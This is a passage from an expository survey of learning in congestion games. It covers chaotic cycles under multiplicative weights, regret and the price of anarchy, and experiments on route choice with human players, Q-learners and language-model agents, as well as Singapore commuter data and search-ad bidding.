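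If the roads differ, more traffic eventually produces chaos. In an example where the equilibrium puts 70% of travellers on one road, Chotibut and colleagues find that as traffic grows, play cycles every two rounds, then every four, and then becomes irregular and never repeats. This is chaos in Li and Yorke's sense, which means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often. The average share of travellers on each road over time still converges to its equilibrium value, so long-run averages do not reveal the chaos.

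The swings raise total cost more when the cost of each road rises more steeply with load. Piliouras and colleagues extended the calculation to two identical roads with cost equal to load raised to the power p. The even split becomes unstable once a, now about εNᵖ, exceeds 2ᵖ⁺¹/p. As a grows, nearly everyone crowds onto one road and then the other, and the cost approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum. The worst non-atomic equilibrium for costs of this degree is only of order p/ln p times the optimum. For p = 10, the ratio is 1,024 for the cycle and about 3.5 for the worst equilibrium. The bound for atomic games is much looser, and 2ᵖ lies within it. For p = 2, that bound is about 9.6, while the ratio for the cycle is 4.

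Learning rules other than multiplicative weights also behave this way. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) proves similar results for a family of rules that balance past costs against a penalty for extreme probabilities. With some penalties, the same game can have both a stable equilibrium and chaos, and the travellers' starting point determines which they reach. Chaos is therefore possible even when learners return to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

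The penalties in that family become infinitely steep near 0 and 1, but chaos can occur without this. Piliouras and colleagues give an example with gradient descent, which shifts traffic in proportion to the difference in cost between two roads. The first road always costs 2/3. The second costs (2/3)x, where x is its share of the traffic, until x reaches 0.7, and beyond that its cost rises with slope 5. At a learning rate of 1, if the second road starts with a share of 0.1, its share moves to 0.7, then 0.9, then back to 0.1. Li and Yorke proved that a cycle of three rounds implies chaos. Over this cycle both roads cost 2/3 on average, but the average cost per traveller is 0.84, because the second road is most crowded when its cost is highest.

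### Why the cycles do not refute the bound

In the cycle at a = 10, each road carries half the traffic on average. A traveller who always took the same road would therefore incur a cost of N/2 per round, compared with 0.986N for those who follow multiplicative weights. Their regret stays at about 0.49N per round. This is consistent with Roughgarden's theorem, which allows for extra cost in proportion to regret.

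All of the excess cost here is regret, because the best fixed road costs N/2 on average, which is also the optimum. Chotibut and colleagues' formulas give the same result for unequal roads whose costs are proportional to load, with regret and excess cost per traveller both equal to a constant times the variance of the share on one road. If regret fell to zero, the swings would have to die out.

Multiplicative weights has low regret only if its learning rate ε is small enough for the range of costs. In a congestion game that range can grow with the number of agents, so a fixed ε that works well with a few agents can be far too large with many.

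### How small the steps must be

On the two identical roads, any learning rate below about 4/N restores convergence. Piliouras and colleagues argue that independent travellers cannot choose such a rate because they do not know the total traffic or the exact shape of the cost curve. The rate that converges fastest near equilibrium is about 2ᵖ/(pNᵖ). When p = 4, doubling the traffic divides this rate by 16.

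But travellers need not hit the best rate exactly, as they could err on the low side. With costs equal to load and a = 0.2, a twentieth of the critical value, a small deviation still shrinks by a tenth each round and loses 90% of its size in 22 rounds. They do still need to know a rough upper limit on the scale of costs, particularly when cost curves are steep.

Palaiopanos and colleagues studied a slightly different version of multiplicative weights, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε·cost instead of (1 − ε) to the power of the cost. They proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in every atomic congestion game if all choices start with positive probability. The learning rate can be constant and can differ between players, provided the multiplier stays positive. The proof shows that the expected potential falls in every round until play stops changing.

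The two rules behave differently in the paper's smallest example, where two players choose between two roads, each road costs half its number of users, and ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰. If both players start with a 60% chance of taking the first road, the usual rule follows the a = 5 row of the table and ends up in a cycle. The modified rule moves both players to 50.002% in one round. From this symmetric start it leads to the coin-tossing equilibrium, which costs 3/2 times the optimum, so convergence does not ensure efficiency. The players still need an upper limit on costs to keep the multiplier positive.

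Critics also worry about how long learning takes. Chotibut and colleagues note that theorists usually scale costs to lie between 0 and 1, so a small regret is a small fraction of the worst traffic jam the city could produce. On two identical roads, the standard regret bound needs about 111,000 rounds to bring regret down to 1% of the optimal cost, which is three centuries of daily commuting. For m roads and costs of degree p, Piliouras and colleagues estimate that the time grows at least as fast as m²ᵖ, a factor of 100 million for ten roads and p = 4. These figures come from general guarantees, and play can settle much sooner, as the a = 2 row shows. But Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related rule failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy method.

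Shrinking the learning rate over time does not prevent chaos if traffic grows quickly enough. With a rate of 1/√n in round n, traffic that grows in proportion to √n can keep the system chaotic forever. If each round is a day, traffic would have to grow tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000, about 27 years later, and few cities' traffic grows that fast.

People may not use such small steps. Bielawski and colleagues cite studies of human play that estimate learning rates much larger than those the regret bounds require, and they expect travellers to react more strongly as delays get worse. But anyone caught in the a = 10 cycle could roughly halve their delay by staying on one road. If more than 60% of travellers did so, split evenly between the roads, the swings would die out, because the effective value of a is proportional to the share of travellers who still switch.

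### Pointless costs without regret

Even when regret vanishes, players may behave irrationally. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game in which two players choose between two roads, each with a cost equal to its number of users. Each player can also pay a fee φ, between 0 and 1/2, which brings no benefit. Paying the fee is a strictly dominated strategy because taking the same road without paying is better whatever the opponent does.

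The players take different roads, swap every round, and always pay the fee, so each has a cost of 1 + φ per round. A player who stayed on one road and never paid would be alone on it half the time and share it the other half, at an average cost of 1.5. Since 1 + φ is less than 1.5, neither player has any regret in the long run, although both waste φ in every round.

Piliouras and colleagues turn this into a no-regret algorithm. Each player stores a schedule of moves and the costs it expects. It follows the schedule as long as the actual costs match, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret rule if they ever differ. Its average regret therefore falls towards zero against any opponent, but two players who both use the algorithm pay the fee forever.

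The welfare bound still holds because it depends only on total costs and on comparisons with fixed choices. The optimal social cost is 2 and the players incur 2(1 + φ), so the ratio is 1 + φ, well within 5/2. If the fee were above 1/2, a fixed road without it would cost less and the players would have regret. Below that level, taking turns saves them more than the fee adds, so they have no regret against fixed choices. They would still have swap regret, since replacing "this road with the fee" by "this road without it" saves φ every time.

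The construction shows that no-regret learners do not always avoid dominated strategies, but it does not describe how the usual learning rules behave. Under multiplicative weights, the weight on paying the fee falls relative to the weight on not paying it in every round, whatever the opponent does. With a fee of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, a player who starts equally likely to pay or not is only about 1.5% as likely to pay as not to pay after 100 rounds.

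## Experiments with people, reinforcement learners and language models

Low regret is an assumption about the players, and only experiments can show whether people or language models satisfy it. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had eighteen people play a laboratory game on Braess's network. Each person chose a route from O to D in each of 40 rounds. Each of the two original routes had one road that cost every user 10 points times the number of users, and one that cost a fixed 210 points.

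Without the bridge, nine drivers take each route at equilibrium, and each driver's cost is 90 + 210 = 300. With a free bridge linking the two load-dependent roads, everyone takes it, and each driver's cost rises to 180 + 180 = 360. If drivers start each round with 400 points and keep what is left, the bridge cuts each driver's equilibrium earnings from 100 points to 40.

An average of 14.82 of the 18 players took the bridge anyway, according to *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), a later study that used the same game with language models. Rapoport and colleagues found that players converged on the equilibrium routes as they gained experience, despite the sharp fall in earnings. Gisches and Rapoport saw convergence whether players could see everyone's choices and payoffs or only their own payoff.

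### What the 18-player game can test

Let u drivers use the first load-dependent road and v the second. The total cost with the bridge is

10u² + 210(18 − u) + 10v² + 210(18 − v),

which is lowest when u and v are each 10 or 11. The minimum is 5,360, for example with eight drivers on each old route and two on the bridge. The equilibrium total is 6,480, or 1.21 times the minimum. The worst outcome puts all 18 drivers on the same old route, at a total of 7,020, or 1.31 times the minimum. No behaviour could break the 5/2 bound here, so the experiment cannot test the bound. It can test whether players have low regret.

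Regret is easy to calculate in this game because the bridge is always the best choice. It replaces a road costing 210 with one costing at most 180. If m drivers are on an old route, each could save 20 + 10m points by taking the bridge. The average numbers of people on the two old routes were 1.72 and 1.47, which implies an average regret of at least 6 points per round, since variation between rounds can only raise the figure.

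As regret falls to zero, everyone ends up on the bridge and the total cost rises to 6,480. The planner's outcome is the best one, but in it each of the 16 drivers on the old routes could save 100 points by switching, so low regret rules it out along with the worst outcome.

### GPT-4o in the same game

Goodyear and colleagues replaced the people with 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt had to include a record of earlier rounds, either as the full chat or as a summary. The record gave either the agent's payoffs or its regrets (how much the best route in each round would have saved). It also listed either the agent's own choices alone or the number of drivers on every route. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

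| Record | Feedback | Own choices only | Everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat | Payoffs | 8.25 | 4.74 |
| Full chat | Regrets | 17.52 | 9.90 |
| Summary | Payoffs | 15.90 | 10.88 |
| Summary | Regrets | 17.71 | 17.36 |

Multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, averaged 13.87 over the same 40 rounds. Depending on the prompt, the same model was either much closer to equilibrium than people and multiplicative weights were, or much further from it. In the worst condition, the same calculation as before gives an average regret of at least 64 points per round, ten times the corresponding lower bound for people.

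Information about other drivers reduced bridge use in every row. Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' explanations and suggest that agents given this information sometimes followed the crowd, and that those given the full chat often reacted only to the latest round. They describe these observations as anecdotal.

The high scores are weaker evidence of learning than they look. The prompt listed the cost of every road, so an agent could have worked out before the first round that the bridge was always cheaper. In half of the conditions, agents also saw how much they had lost by not choosing the best route.

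In the game without the bridge, the researchers' measure of regret is stricter than external regret because it compares each choice with the best route in that round. Even a driver who tossed a coin would show regret. The route counts are easier to interpret. About 40% of agents took the less crowded route when given summaries, but only about 15% did when given full chats, compared with 50% at equilibrium. Summaries raised payoffs in this game but generally lowered them in the game with the bridge, because agents given summaries used the bridge more.

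### Newer models on two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested newer models in a simpler game. In each of 60 rounds, fifty agents chose between two identical roads. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using it, so trips took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in most conditions, a daily traffic broadcast.

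With no broadcast, copies of GPT-5.4-mini switched back and forth between the two roads together and averaged 96 minutes. An agent that stayed on one road would have averaged about 61, so regret was about 35 minutes per round. Multiplicative weights with too large a learning rate produces the same kind of cycle.

A tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before cut the average travel time to 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. About 96% of the agents chose the other road and stayed there, averaging 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut this to 26.4 by switching alone. Since the same road stayed crowded, such an agent's regret against always using the emptier road was close to 69 minutes per round. All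 ten groups remained in this pattern when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

In one of these runs, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. These reasons may not reflect how the model chose, and every prompt had asked the agents to consider other drivers' reactions. Even so, adding the previous day's travel times to the warning lowered the average only to 86 minutes.

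The effect varied between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering lowered its average under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But neither a newer model nor more reasoning guarantees low regret. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes.

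Other evidence suggests that language models can do better. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes a 20-day experiment in which language-model travellers reached equal travel times on two routes. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents approach Nash-like play if they learn from experience to predict what others will do and respond well to those predictions. The agents stuck on the crowded road did not meet this condition, since they kept expecting others to leave it after many days of evidence to the contrary.

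People given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. Six groups of 20 averaged 61.8 minutes, about what they would have averaged by choosing roads with coin tosses. When Ezaki and colleagues put five people in groups with 15 GPT-5.4-mini agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 43.5 minutes and the agents 80.2. The overall average was 71 minutes, compared with about 96 for groups of 20 agents. Here, unlike in Braess's network, players who acted on their own regret also reduced the total travel time.

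### Q-learners and their designers

Simulations with simpler learners make it possible to vary the learning rule itself. Carissimo and colleagues ran 100 Q-learners on Braess's network for 100,000 rounds. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of each route's cost. After taking a route and incurring a cost c, it updates that route's estimate to

Q + α(c − Q),

where α is the learning rate. It then takes the route with the lowest estimate, except that in 1% of rounds it picks a route at random.

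The agents either settled near the equilibrium cost of 2 or kept cycling at a lower average cost. In each cycle, the average cost dropped suddenly towards the optimum of 1.5, then drifted back up. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to delayed updates, because an agent updates only its estimate for the route it has just used, and its other estimates go out of date. When agents also learned at the same rate from routes they had not taken, the cycles disappeared and the average cost rose. A shared learning rate of about 0.6 to 0.8 gave the lowest costs.

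These savings depend on regret. Let g and h be the shares of agents on the two old routes. Ignoring the small effect of one agent on the load, switching to the bridge would save g for an agent on the first route and h for one on the second. Average regret is therefore g² + h², and the average cost is

2 − g(1 − g) − h(1 − h).

At the optimum, g and h are both 1/2, so the average cost is 1.5 and the average regret is 1/2. If regret falls to zero, g and h do too, and the average cost returns to 2. Q-learners can have a lower average cost than at equilibrium only because they fail to learn that the bridge is better for each of them.

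That gives the designer of a single agent a reason to change its learning rate. When all the other agents had a rate of 0.6, an agent did best with a rate of about 0.01, which averages out more of the noise in its costs. When the others learned very slowly, a fast learner did better. So no single rate was an equilibrium of the game in which designers choose the rates. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers would end up with a mixture of rates and little or no improvement on the equilibrium cost of 2. Their experiments support this conclusion less directly than the claim that no single rate is an equilibrium, because they tested one agent at a time against a given population and inferred the mixture.

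Giving agents a common objective removes the conflict between them. In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025, written in the early 2000s), every router learned from the trip times of all packets. The routers learned to avoid choices that would have helped their own packets at the expense of the rest, but with a shared objective they were no longer selfish players.

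### The price of learning

Average cost over a long run can hide slow learning at the start. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) therefore defines the price of learning at time t as the expected social cost of the agents' behaviour at that time, divided by the lowest possible social cost. Unlike the price of anarchy, it does not require an equilibrium.

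One paper simulated 200 Q-learners in a two-source version of Braess's network, with half starting from each source. When all agents had equal learning rates, their total cost ended up between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When the rates were unequal, the faster learners had persistently shorter trips, although the price of learning was similar. The paper gives a price of anarchy of 1.33 for this network, based on total costs of 300 at the optimum and 400 at equilibrium. However, the road costs it lists give an equilibrium total of 400 with or without the new link, so they do not reproduce the change from 300 to 400. This makes the efficiency figures less reliable than the comparison between the groups.

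The second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling to Centraal station from the west and the east. Its equilibrium is optimal in all three stages of expansion, so the price of anarchy is always 1. The table gives the equilibrium figures and the results when one group learned up to five times as fast as the other.

| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | Extra average cost for western commuters at equilibrium | Result with unequal learning rates |
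|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.00 | Total cost reached the optimum, but slowly |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 | Total cost reached the optimum, but western commuters ended up worse off than at equilibrium if eastern ones learned faster |
| With a further link from the west to Amstel | 6,648 | 4.52 | For some ratios, total cost stayed above the optimum |

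With the most unequal rates, the price of learning stayed well above 1 for thousands of rounds in the first two networks. At one commute per working day, 1,000 rounds would take about four years. In the third network, it never reached 1 for some ratios. This may be because Michailidis and colleagues gradually reduced their agents' exploration, so agents that settled on a poor route late in a run had little chance to find a better one. Carissimo and colleagues kept exploration constant.

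Results from Braess's network are also weak evidence of how often bad outcomes occur, because Braess designed it to have one. In *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, Wesley and Brown (2026) generated 18,000 random problems in which up to six agents chose which of up to nine resources to cover. Any equilibrium in these problems is guaranteed to achieve at least half of the greatest possible value. When agents took turns choosing their best response, even the worst order of play achieved 96% of the greatest possible value on average. These problems are not congestion games, and each agent's payoff equalled its contribution to the total, but the results show that typical outcomes can be much better than the worst-case guarantee.

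### Commuters in Singapore

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know how long an alternative route would have taken. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) estimated this from other people's trips. They used data from 15,875 students in Singapore who carried sensors for up to four days, and grouped those who lived within about 400 metres of one another, left within the same 20 minutes, went to the same school and used the same type of transport. A student's "imitation-regret" was how much longer their trip took than the fastest in their group.

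Among students other than the fastest, imitation-regret had a mean of about 6 minutes and a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds, on trips averaging about 29 minutes. Unlike external regret, imitation-regret compares each trip with the best one that day, and it does not account for faster routes that nobody in the group took.

Some of the 6 minutes may be luck. The fastest trip in a group partly depends on traffic lights, waiting times and exactly where the student lives, so even students on the same route can show imitation-regret. In 113 of the 230 groups with the same members on at least two days, the same student was always fastest. If most of these groups were pairs observed on two days, chance alone would give about the same proportion. Among students who always used the same type of transport, about 94% also kept to the same route, perhaps because they had found a good one or just out of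 habit.

To estimate inefficiency, Monnot and colleagues divided the recorded travel times by the times Google's directions service gave for light traffic. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. No planner could beat travel times on empty roads, so the ratio is an upper limit on how far the observed traffic was from the optimum. Some congestion is unavoidable when many people travel at once, so the ratio does not show how much of the delay better routing could have removed. It also does not rule out a worse equilibrium that Singapore's commuters did not reach. An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), estimated the price of anarchy at between 1.11 and 1.22. Monnot and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who inferred demand and cost curves from traffic speeds on roads in eastern Massachusetts and estimated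 the price of anarchy there at about 1.5.

### Bids for search advertisements

Researchers can see advertisers' bids but not what a click is worth to them. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) studied Microsoft's search auctions, where an advertiser pays, for each click, the lowest bid that would have kept its position. For each possible value of a click, they calculated the advertiser's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with the best fixed bid. The most plausible values are those that imply little regret.

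By this method, advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value. Some of each advertiser's listings (combinations of a keyword and an advertisement) had almost no regret. Most had regret spread well above zero, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the advertisers were still learning to bid.

The method infers value and regret together, so a low estimate of regret does not independently confirm that an advertiser had low regret. Another value might fit the same bids with more regret. A high estimate is also ambiguous because the method assumes that a click's value stays constant, so an advertiser whose sales vary by season could appear to have regret while bidding sensibly. Nekipelov and colleagues cite a proof that no-regret bidders in this type of auction achieve at least 30% of the greatest possible total value. We cannot tell from bids alone how much these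 advertisers achieved, because that also depends on what each click was worth.
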